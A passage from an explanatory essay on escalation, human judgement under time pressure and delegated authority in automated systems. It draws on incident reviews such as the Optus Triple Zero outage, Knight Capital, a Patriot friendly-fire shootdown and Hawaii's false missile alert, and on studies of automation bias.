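The fourth step of the ladder deals with this by limiting ownership to a set time, say three minutes. If the owner neither decides nor asks for longer in that time, ownership lapses and paging resumes. Occasionally the first owner's request for more time will get lost, and two people will consider the same closure. That is a nuisance, but the unique number on the decision request lets the software discard the second answer if it agrees with the first. If the answers conflict, the software needs a rule,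 set in advance, for whose decision counts.

### Optus: two tickets and no owner

Alerts can also arrive over a working network and prompt no action. On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus, an Australian phone company, stopped many of its customers from reaching Triple Zero, the national emergency number. No AI was involved. James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed and that the outage is linked to two deaths.

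Optus commissioned an independent review from the executive Kerry Schott and released it that December. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, republished a detailed account of it. Optus's contractor Nokia had locked a gateway at an exchange in South Australia without first diverting the traffic. Ordinary calls soon went through another gateway, but most emergency calls did not.

The warnings began within minutes. The times below come from EFTM (2025) and the timeline Optus gave a Senate inquiry, which Information Age published.

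| Time | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12:20 a.m. | A spike in Nokia's monitoring graphs | Nokia opened a ticket and attributed the spike to the planned work |
| 12:47 a.m. | Automated emails reporting more failed calls | Optus opened its own ticket and asked Nokia whether the upgrade was responsible |
| After the work | Checks that showed call failures rising | Engineers missed the increase |
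| From 10:13 a.m. | Five customers who could not reach Triple Zero | The call centre did not pass their reports on |
| 1:15 p.m. | Calls from the South Australian ambulance service | Optus tested emergency calls and declared a major incident at 1:51 |

By 12:53 a.m., engineers from Optus and Nokia were discussing the warnings in a chat, but neither company took charge of finding out which calls were failing. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure confined to some regions. It took about 13 hours to recognise the failure. Service returned within minutes once Optus asked Nokia to unlock the gateway.

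Following a script, call centre staff first checked that the caller was not in immediate danger, then looked for a fault in the phone or the nearby network. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* quotes the review's explanation that staff assumed a technical problem because nobody had told them about an outage. Nobody could have told them, because the engineers had not recognised the outage either. A faulty phone is a reasonable guess for a single complaint, but a rule that two similar complaints within an hour go to the network engineers would have raised the alarm that morning, when the second call came at 10:47.

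#### The news of the deaths

Information moved just as slowly inside the company after the repair. In the afternoon, executives heard that ten calls had failed. At 7:50 p.m. the count rose to 100. The head of corporate affairs learned of this about 15 minutes later but did not tell the chief executive. At 8:43 p.m. a customer reported the first death to Optus staff during a call to check on people who had failed to get through. At 12:25 a.m. the manager of the contact centre emailed several vice-presidents and a director about two deaths. The chief executive said nobody saw the email until later that morning. He learned of the deaths by phone at about 7:45 a.m., 11 hours after the first report.

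The email was adequate as a record but poor as an alert. An escalation ladder that moved to the next person every five minutes would have tried ten people in under an hour. It would also have needed correct contact details, and the review found mistyped and out-of-date email addresses at Optus.

#### Carelessness or ambiguity?

Schott listed at least ten mistakes and wrote that only "a lack of care about a critical service" and a lack of discipline in following procedure could explain them. She found it astounding that engineers had attributed alerts to the upgrade when the upgrade might have caused the trouble. According to Information Age, the chief executive similarly told the Senate committee, "This is totally personnel failure".

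Hochstein, who warned that AI agents on call could make incidents worse, disputes this in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*. He argues that anyone who has run a live system knows its signals are often ambiguous, and that the review does not establish whether these were. The review labels decisions as mistakes without asking why they made sense at the time. One engineer isolated the firewall to be cautious, and another correctly carried out a procedure that three reviewers had approved, but the review counts both actions as mistakes.

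Optus's timeline offers some support for Hochstein. The automated emails reported failed calls without identifying them as emergency calls, and ordinary calls also failed briefly before connecting through another gateway. Fifteen earlier firewall upgrades in the same programme had succeeded. An engineer on the night shift had good reason to expect a few harmless alerts.

Some of the ten mistakes did involve a failure to follow the process, so Hochstein overstates his case when he writes that none did. Engineers missed a meeting that the plan required them to attend, and the staff responsible for checking the result overlooked rising failures. The customers' reports were also much clearer than the graphs, since all five callers described the fault correctly.

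An engineer's guess can be sensible and still lead to disaster. Suppose that one upgrade in 100 blocks emergency calls and sets off an alert, and that 30 of the other 99 set off the same alert harmlessly. An engineer who dismisses the alert as a side effect of maintenance is right 30 times out of 31. But the one wrong guess can leave people without an ambulance for hours, and a test call that would catch the mistake takes a minute. Telling engineers to take more care does little to prevent this, because they keep seeing the alert turn out to be harmless. A better rule is that nobody can close an alert as "planned work" until a test has shown that the service still works. At the intake, a technician who is calibrating one sensor would have to check the water with another before dismissing an oil alert.

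Optus has since moved in this direction. Its chief executive said in February 2026 that the company now makes about 2,000 test calls to Triple Zero a day, region by region (TelSoc, *CommsDay Story of the Week*, 2026). Optus has also cut the time it takes to identify failed calls from around 12 hours to about 90 minutes.

The company's treatment of its staff could undermine these improvements. Information Age reported that its chairman promised financial penalties and, in appropriate cases, dismissals. If the signals really were ambiguous, engineers may decide that putting their name on an alert is risky. Schott suggested that poor morale in the offshore teams might discourage people from challenging errors, and recommended that staff with doubts escalate them outside their own group.

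The regulator's case is unlikely to settle the argument. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA, 2026) alleges in the Federal Court that Optus breached two obligations, to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it, on 1,005 occasions. The case was filed on 30 July, and Optus was reviewing the claims (The Business Times, *Australian regulator commences court proceedings against Singtel's Optus*, 2026). The court has to decide whether Optus broke the law, which depends more on what happened to the calls than on what the engineers were thinking at 12:53 a.m.

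### Knight Capital: 97 emails before the market opened

On 1 August 2012, the American stock-trading firm Knight Capital had almost an hour and a half of warning before an error that cost it more than $460 million, according to the order that the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued against the firm in October 2013.

Knight had installed new trading software over the preceding days, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using years earlier. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Any order that relied on the new software and reached the eighth server would start the old function, which no longer detected when an order was complete and would keep trading.

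At about 8:01 a.m. an internal system at Knight began sending emails to a group of staff that named the order-routing software and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally look at them when they arrived.

The emails were delivered, but no one acted on them. They went to a group, so no particular person had to respond, and they didn't ask for a reply. The firm's software also didn't raise a separate alert as unanswered messages accumulated. The text was harder to interpret than it seems in hindsight, because someone who knew that Power Peg was obsolete might have been reassured to read that it was disabled.

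In the first 45 minutes of trading, the router made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. Its staff still did not use the emails to diagnose the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused more orders to activate Power Peg there. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

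Knight could have started an escalation ladder at the first email, or at the third to avoid waking people for a single stray error. But paging alone would have left the firm with no plan for what to do if nobody responded before the market opened. Knight could have required a named person to account for every unexplained error from the order router before connecting it to the market. If nobody had done so by 9:30, the router would have stayed offline, and the firm would have lost some of that morning's business.

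## Human judgement under time pressure and impairment

An escalation path has to leave the named person who accepts a request enough time to think. The time available is the time until harm minus the time needed to detect the problem, deliver the request, acknowledge it and carry out the decision.

### A time budget for the intake

Contaminated water takes 12 minutes to drift from the upstream sensor to the river intake. Suppose the AI needs two minutes of readings to rule out a brief fluctuation, the manager needs one minute to find the phone and open the message, and the valve takes four minutes to close. On a good link, messages take ten seconds each way. On the slow link, the software tries the app for one minute and the landline for two before switching to the satellite messenger, which takes 30 seconds each way.

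| | Good link | Slow link |
|---|---|---|
| Time until harm | 12 min | 12 min |
| Detection | 2 min | 2 min |
| Delivery | 10 s | 3 min 30 s |
| Acknowledgement | 1 min | 1 min |
| Returning the decision and closing the valve | 4 min 10 s | 4 min 30 s |
| Left for judgement | 4 min 40 s | 1 min |

If the manager needs three minutes to compare the sensor charts and look through the plant's camera, the good link leaves enough time. The slow link leaves one minute, and the charts and pictures don't get through, so the manager has to message a worker at the plant to walk to the river and look for oil, which might take five minutes. Sending the request over all channels at once would raise the time for judgement to four minutes, but that is still too short.

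A utility manager with only one minute left to answer a request can read it but can't check whether it is right, so approval is a formality. The utility has to make the decision in advance, either by delegating authority or by choosing an acceptable fallback action.

When the link is good, the software can page the manager at the first high reading, while the AI is still confirming it. The 70 seconds of delivery and acknowledgement then overlap with detection, which leaves 5 minutes 50 seconds for judgement. However, the manager also gets extra pages for brief high readings that the AI does not confirm.

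Reply times can reveal approvals that have become a formality. A careful reply takes at least four minutes, one to open the message and three to check. If the manager's replies take two minutes on average and follow the exponential distribution assumed earlier, about 86% arrive in under four minutes (1 − e^(−4/2)), too soon to have included a full check.

### Following advice in a hurry

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking. The term also covers missing a problem because the machine raised no alert, as happened to FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio. Most experiments with AI, however, measure how often people follow wrong advice.

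In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested whether a deadline makes people more likely to be misled by wrong AI advice. They asked 28 pathology staff, most of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model that made substantial errors on about half the images. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold used in DNA sequencing. Wrong advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% either way.

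The countdown raised average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it). In cases where the AI had turned a correct answer wrong, the average error rose from 19 to 28 percentage points with the countdown, though each average covers only 19 cases. Overall, the AI made estimates more accurate on average, with or without the countdown. But it made answers to the yes-or-no question at the 25% threshold worse, correcting 29 wrong answers and turning 38 right ones wrong.

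Time pressure had a larger effect in an online experiment reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023). The 316 participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give to sick aliens, and some had help from an AI whose advice was wrong or second-best 40% of the time. When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, people gave the same faulty answer as the AI 41% of the time without a timer and 59% of the time with one. When people under time pressure had to answer before seeing the advice, they gave the AI's faulty answer 44% of the time, but took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41 seconds. Their overall scores were about the same in both arrangements, since following the AI quickly also helps whenever it is right.

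An earlier experiment by the same researchers found no significant rise among 159 people who alternated between timed and untimed blocks. Participants kept working fast after the timer disappeared, which may have hidden the effect. A manager who has spent a stormy evening answering quickly might also rush a request that allows more time.

#### Does training help?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. The cadets then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the test in 2022. Those percentages appear to also include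 trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8% and 18%.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, but this is weak evidence of widespread distrust because the figure probably includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round used AI advice, which makes about 524 trials, and the analysis covers nearly all of them (516). Cadets also changed their answers less often in general, so some of their resistance to bad advice may reflect a reluctance to switch rather than an ability to recognize bad advice.

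Other tasks produce far higher error rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A utility can't take its error rate from any of these studies, so it has to test its own staff on a set of recommendations that includes some wrong ones.

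The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. At the intake, refusing a closure should therefore take no more keystrokes than approving it.

### Deciding just after waking

If the request wakes the manager at 2 a.m., sleep inertia (the grogginess and poorer performance that follow waking) makes the decision harder. It typically takes 15 to 30 minutes to clear, according to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*, so the intake's 12 minutes could pass before the manager is fully alert. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* reports that some studies found effects lasting up to two hours, and that sleep inertia can be worse after earlier sleep loss, on waking from deep sleep, or on waking between about 3 and 5 a.m. A manager who acknowledges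 the request may not stay awake to deal with it. A firefighter quoted in *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments* remembered pressing the button on a pager and going straight back to sleep.

Sleepiness impairs some kinds of judgement more than others. In *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (2022), Frech, Häusser and colleagues phoned 104 students and staff of a German university, one group between 2:30 and 4 p.m. and the other between 2:30 and 4 a.m. Everyone filled in an online questionnaire immediately after the call. Some questions included a number that could pull the answer towards it, such as a seller's opening price, much as an AI's estimate might influence a manager. The people woken at night felt sleepier and reported making less effort, but the numbers did not sway them more than they swayed the daytime group. The researchers had preregistered the study, so this null result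 deserves some weight, although nothing important depended on the answers. They also cite an earlier study in which junior officers, woken early for a simulated crisis, made markedly worse decisions than a daytime group.

Santhi, Groeger and colleagues (2013), in *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance*, tested 11 people in a laboratory and found that every ability they measured was impaired on waking, speed more than accuracy. If that holds for the intake's manager, extra time would help. A three-minute check that took 50% longer would use 4 minutes 30 seconds, which just fits the time available on the good link but is far too long for the slow one.

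Neither experiment included advice from a machine, so a designer still has to guess how readily a newly woken manager would follow a wrong recommendation. It is safer to have someone with authority awake on nights when the river is in flood.

### Explanations and confidence figures

An explanation can help a hurried person judge a recommendation, but it also takes time to read. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, the AI gave a one-line reason that participants could verify on the screen, and people under time pressure still followed more of its faulty advice. Since all the advice came with a reason, the experiment can't show whether the reasons helped.

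Results on confidence displays are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of medical studies, found only two that tested these displays. In one, clinicians made better diagnoses overall when they could see how certain the AI was, but they did worse when it reported high certainty. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. The review also describes a study in which people agreed with an AI more often when it told them what to do than when it neutrally described what it had found.

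West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often (8.5% versus 4.6%) when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, and testing is normally a good reason to trust a system. In the experiment, though, chance determined whether the advice was right, so hearing about the testing could not help cadets judge whether a particular piece of advice was correct.

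Visual explanations have the same weakness. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays with the AI's verdict and a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that influenced it. Accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI was right and fell by 4.8% when it was wrong, or by 9.6% among students. Experience does not reliably protect people either. The ten clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* followed the AI 86% of the time on average, and the more experienced ones complied more, the opposite of the pattern among the pathologists and radiologists.

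These studies mostly compared displays and did not vary the deadline, so they offer only indirect guidance for a manager with four minutes to decide. They do suggest that showing a high confidence figure without explaining its basis can do harm.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The battery used conventional automation rather than AI, but the Patriot crew had about one minute to judge the system's classification of the aircraft.

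The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Patriot computer classified targets partly by flight profile, and its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A Tornado descending towards its base met those criteria. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

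The battery also queried the aircraft through IFF (Identification Friend or Foe), a system that sends a coded signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. No reply came, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying the aircraft, so the crew's check added little independent evidence, even though it seemed to confirm the classification.

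#### What communications would have changed

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that voice and data links would have given them. The board thought a better picture would probably have improved their chances of recognising the Tornado as friendly despite its silence. They needed that picture before the symbol appeared, because one minute left little time to request it from headquarters.

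The missing links may also have contributed to the battery's lack of codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that coalition aircraft used alongside the encrypted Mode 4. The battery could query Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's failure to respond was also a communications failure, caused by equipment on the aircraft.

Other contributory factors, unrelated to communications, included the broad criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. If this crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board also criticised the planning of aircraft routes, which had not accounted for where the batteries were.

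### Does a person with seconds to decide add safety?

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that people should stay actively involved because risk rises when human engagement weakens, and that passive oversight is among the most dangerous arrangements. They propose mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, with outputs that operators can question. They accept that in highly autonomous systems, human judgement moves earlier, to design and authorisation.

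The experiments give this side some support. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received, though they had only seconds to identify each aircraft. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, the half of participants who relied less on faulty advice scored higher than both the AI alone and people without an AI. The Patriot case also supports this side, because a crew that had practised spotting false alarms might have waited long enough for the classification to change.

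Critics reply that a person who receives only the machine's evidence, and has no time to look for more, cannot provide an independent check. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. On this view, the people who set the Patriot's criteria made the decision long before the Tornado took off, and the crew only gave the final command.

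The aftermath supports the first half of that criticism better than the second. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence, and Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The official findings did not fault the last people in the chain, though organisations sometimes do, as Optus's chief executive did.

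Removing the human is risky, and so is a hurried human veto. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

At the intake, a hurried refusal can be worse than no refusal. Suppose the AI requests 100 closures and is right about 80. A manager with time to check might refuse 15 of the 20 needless closures and, by mistake, 4 of the 80 necessary ones. A manager without time who refuses one request in ten on a hunch would stop 2 needless closures and 8 necessary ones. The utility can reverse a needless closure in forty minutes, but a mistaken refusal lets contaminated water into the plant, so closing automatically is better when there is no time to check.

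That result depends on the closure being reversible. A missile strike on an aircraft cannot be undone, so a pause before firing is worth more, although waiting would have endangered the crew if the threat had been real. In either case, a person adds safety by having information the machine lacks or time to check its output. If the manager has neither, the utility should name the person who approved the automatic rule as the accountable human and log how much time the manager had.

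### What helps people decide

Asking for the person's own judgement first is the method with the most direct evidence from work with AI. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment it added about 14 seconds, which fits within 4 minutes 40 seconds. The intake's software could send the readings, ask for the manager's judgement, and only then show its recommendation. But the extra exchange would take a minute on the satellite link, so this method is better suited to good links.

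Checklists have strong support from medicine. In a simulation trial by Arriaga and colleagues (2013), 17 operating-room teams missed 6% of life-saving steps during surgical emergencies when they had checklists and 23% when they worked from memory. The trial covered emergencies with known procedures, so it says little about unfamiliar ones. At the intake, a printed card by the manager's bed could ask four questions:

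- How old is the newest reading?
- Do two separate sensors agree?
- Could rain or maintenance explain the readings?
- Which mistake would be harder to undo?

The age of the data belongs at the top. In 2012 the US National Transportation Safety Board warned pilots that weather-radar images in the cockpit could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age on the display, and it cited two fatal accidents. The display counted from when a computer assembled the image, which was later than when the radar scanned the sky. These accidents are weaker evidence than a trial, but they support the intake console's rule of counting a reading's age from when the sensor took it.

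Asking for one decision at a time reduces the load further. Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers have mainly linked automation bias to multitasking, though it also occurs when people have a single task. The Zurich controller at Überlingen was working at two workstations and dealing with a faulty telephone when he needed to notice two aircraft. At the intake, a request that groups several sensors' readings should still contain only one question about them.

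## Who may decide when the accountable person cannot be reached

A manager who is on a plane can't use a checklist kept by the bed. The escalation ladder at the river intake would pass the decision to the next person on the list, but a deputy who is unsure of their authority to cut off a town's river supply will probably try to phone the manager first. The utility has to settle before the storm who may decide in the manager's place and the limits of that person's authority.

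### Three ways to pass on authority

Under succession, the next person on a list takes over the manager's role. Under delegation, people on site may make certain decisions themselves. The utility can also give the AI advance permission to carry out listed actions, including the fallback action. The table gives invented terms for each.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Scope | End | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
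| Succession: the deputy | The manager has not accepted a request after 3 minutes on every channel | Everything the manager may decide about the intake | The manager returns, hears a briefing and confirms the handover | The deputy lists every decision at the briefing |
| Delegation: the shift worker at the plant | No contact with anyone on the list for 5 minutes | Close the intake and draw on the reservoir, but not reopen | Contact returns, or 12 hours pass | A call within 15 minutes of regaining contact |
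| Advance permission: the AI | Two sensors above the limit and no valid reply by the deadline | Close the intake once | The manager or deputy revokes it, or 31 March arrives without a renewal | An immediate message to everyone on the list |

Several of these can apply at once. If the shift worker and the AI both close the valve at 02:20, no harm is done. But if the deputy has just ordered the intake to stay open, the utility needs a rule for whose decision counts. The decision of whoever holds the role should override a standing permission, because that person can consider tonight's conditions, which the author of the permission could not.

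#### Orders of succession

The *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), from the US emergency management agency FEMA, sets detailed rules for keeping federal agencies working through disasters. Each order of succession must list at least three positions and include criteria for activating it and a procedure for telling staff. Copies must be available at every alternate site. Where possible, at least one successor should be somewhere the same disaster is unlikely to reach.

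The lists contain positions rather than names, so they stay valid when somebody resigns. But software can only page a person, so the utility also needs a current roster of who holds each position.

The federal timetable is far too slow for the intake. Agencies have up to 12 hours after activating their plans to account for the staff who run essential functions, while contaminated water takes 12 minutes to drift from the upstream sensor to the intake. A federal agency can usually find out whether its director is incapacitated, but the utility has to treat three minutes of silence as absence, even though the manager may be on another call. The deputy therefore takes over only until the manager returns, and the manager has to be able to take back control easily.

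FEMA requires delegations to be in writing and to state the exact authority and its exceptions, the circumstances that start and end it, how long it lasts, how the holder will be notified, and whether the holder may pass it on. The last item is easy to forget, but if the shift worker at the plant is injured and asks a visiting contractor to watch the valve, the contractor needs to know whether the worker's permission now applies to them. For delegations, FEMA also prefers positions to named individuals, but it accepts that some authority has to stay with named individuals because it depends on training or certification.

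### People on the spot

Under the Incident Command System, which American fire services developed after California's wildfires of 1970, the first qualified responder to arrive takes command and keeps it until someone relieves them. A more senior officer who arrives later does not take over automatically. The two first assess the situation together, and the current commander briefs the newcomer on what has happened, the plan and where everyone is. They then agree on a time for the transfer and announce it to everyone involved.

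With this procedure, everyone knows who is in charge. It also passes on what the first person there knows, since a deputy who takes over the intake by phone may not know that a worker has already gone down to the river. On a poor link, the briefing can be a single text: "Intake closed 02:20. Worker at river. You have command from 02:35." The deputy should repeat it back before the shift worker gives up command.

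Power grid operators need delegated authority because they may have only minutes to act. If demand exceeds supply, they can disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid (load shedding). They should not need to reach an executive before cutting off a city district. A NERC standard on operators' authority, since absorbed into other rules, required companies to give control-room staff both the responsibility and the authority to act in real time.

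On 15 February 2021, during a winter storm, the frequency of the Texas grid stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, generators would have begun to disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole state could have gone dark. Operators ordered local companies to cut off customers, and the frequency recovered. Calling management first could have used up the remaining time.

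People may not use their written authority if they expect to be punished for it. After the 2003 blackout, the American and Canadian investigators recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. The shift worker at the intake needs the same assurance in writing, because if one worker is reprimanded for a needless closure, everyone at the plant will learn to wait for the manager. The worker should then report promptly what happened. Similarly, American power companies have to report large load cuts to the Department of Energy within hours.

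### Advance permission for a machine

The same grids also have relays that automatically disconnect blocks of customers if the frequency falls to a set value, 59.3 hertz in Texas. Engineers chose the threshold and the blocks long beforehand, and nobody approves each disconnection. This is a narrow form of advance permission, with a single measured trigger and a fixed action. An AI that infers contamination from several sensors has a much less predictable trigger, so its permission needs tighter limits on what it may do.

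#### What Directive 3000.09 requires when the link fails

The US Department of Defense (which the government now calls the Department of War) governs autonomy in weapons through Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version required weapons to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage new targets on their own. They could still engage targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

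The rule covered only semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones. Semi-autonomous weapons are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The rule did not cover autonomous weapons, which can select targets without further operator intervention.

People still cite this clause, but the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier text, omits it. The 2023 version mentions "communications degradation" only in its glossary, in a list of possible causes of failure. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions and noted that the newer one repeats this list.

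The closest current rule covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They must complete an attack within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". If the link is down, such a weapon must stop because it cannot obtain input, but a weapon still within its limits may continue without contact.

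Removing the 2012 clause ended an explicit design requirement that semi-autonomous drones not choose their own targets when they lose contact, which an engineer could test by disconnecting the link. A semi-autonomous drone designed to choose its own targets in that situation would still meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, which normally requires approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

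One exemption from senior review covers supervised autonomous weapons that defend an installation against sudden attacks, and the 2023 text extends it to weapons located elsewhere. The operator must be able to intervene and end an engagement, but may have to do so over a network. The directive does not specify what such a weapon should do if it loses that network while still within its limits.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days from early June to update this text and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording may need to check for a newer version.

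The 2012 clause is still a useful model for civilian systems. If the intake AI loses contact while closing the valve on the manager's order, it should finish closing the valve. If readings at a second intake downstream also look suspicious, the AI should not shut that intake unless its list of permissions includes it.

### Authority that lapses unless renewed

Suppose the manager is in town and the deputy is at the plant when a storm cuts the connection between them. The deputy hears nothing for three minutes and takes over. The manager, whose phone still works within the town, does not know this and tells the reservoir's operators to save water because the intake will stay open. The deputy closes the intake. Both followed the plan, but the town may now run short of water. Computer engineers call this a split brain, because two halves of one system each act as if in charge.

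A lease can prevent the manager and the deputy from both being in charge at once. In computing, a lease is a permission that expires at a set time unless the holder renews it, a technique that Cary Gray and David Cheriton described in 1989. The manager's authority might last five minutes, with the manager's phone requesting a renewal from the utility's software every minute. If the link fails, the authority lapses four to five minutes later, and the phone displays "You are no longer in charge of the intake." The software waits until the lease has certainly run out before it appoints the deputy, so the handover works even when the phone and the software cannot communicate.

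The phone must count the five minutes from when it sends the renewal request, because it cannot measure how long the reply took to arrive. The software counts from when it grants the renewal, which is later, so the phone stops first. The two clocks can show different times, but they must run at nearly the same speed, and the software should add a few seconds to its count to allow for any difference in speed.

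With a five-minute lease, the deputy may have to wait up to about five minutes after the link fails, because authority stays with a manager who cannot reach the plant. A 30-minute lease could keep the deputy waiting for half an hour, until long after the contaminated water had reached the intake. A one-minute lease would shorten the delay but would strip the manager of authority during every brief interruption. A lease should last longer than most interruptions on the link and much less time than the decision allows. If the interruptions are too long for that, a lease will not help, and the person at the plant needs authority to act alone.

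Automatic renewal shows only that the manager's phone is on. A manager who has fallen asleep would stay in charge all night, so during a flood the software could also prompt the manager to press a button every hour.

#### Preventing two people from holding the same authority

A network split can cut off the software that grants leases from the people who need it. One remedy is to run the software at three sites and require two of them to agree before anyone takes over. If the network splits in two, at most one side has two sites, so at most one side can appoint someone. If all three sites lose contact with one another, no site can appoint anyone. The plant, where someone most needs to decide, may well be the site that is cut off.

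The manager's instruction to reopen the intake might also wait in a queue for ten minutes and reach the valve after the deputy has taken over. To keep the valve from acting on outdated orders, each new holder of the authority gets a higher number. If the manager's orders carry the number 7 and the deputy's carry 8, the valve's controller rejects any order numbered 7 once it has received one numbered 8. This protection fails if the controller has not yet received anything from the deputy.

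An action that is safe to repeat needs few of these procedures. Several people can hold authority to close the intake, since two orders to close it have the same effect as one. Only the authority to reopen it, or to keep it open against the AI's recommendation, has to belong to one person at a time.

When two authorities may legitimately give opposite orders, a fixed rule about which one to follow is better than asking the recipient to choose. Before the mid-air collision at Überlingen, the controller told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance device gave an instruction to climb. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the device, even if the controller contradicts it.

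### The missile alert in Hawaiʻi

Authority to send an alert does not necessarily include authority to withdraw it. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaiʻi's emergency management agency mistakenly warned the whole state by mobile phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was incoming, and added that this was not a drill. The alert did not involve AI. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated, and Wiley (2018), a member of its staff, described the alert in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

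The agency was holding an exercise during a shift change. A supervisor phoned the incoming staff with a recorded message that opened and closed with the word "exercise" but also contained the sentence "This is not a drill". One warning officer chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. No second person had to agree. The officer said he had believed the attack was real. The FCC was at first unsure whether he had, according to Next TV's *FCC*, but its final report attributes the alert to that belief, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

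By about 8:10, state officials had confirmed with the military that there was no missile. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert in its software, which stopped it from reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already received it. The first official public correction went out on social media at 8:20, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The governor had known since 8:09 that the alert was false but did not post until 8:24, and he later admitted that he had not known his Twitter password.

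Phones showed a correction at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert and about 35 minutes after officials knew it was false. Next TV reported the FCC's finding that the state had no plan for correcting a false alarm, so staff had to choose a type of message and write one while people were still sheltering. They also phoned FEMA for advice at about 8:30. A state spokesman said that working with FEMA had taken time, but FEMA said the state had not needed its approval. Even if FEMA was right, the people on shift evidently weren't sure of their authority.

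McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators on behalf of the FCC that the delay in correcting the alert had made the panic worse. Since the false alert, the state has required two people to send an alert and has prepared a correction that staff can issue at once. The prepared correction has almost no downside, but waiting for a second person in a real attack would use up some of the roughly 20 minutes a missile from North Korea would take to reach Hawaiʻi.

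#### A path for withdrawing an alert

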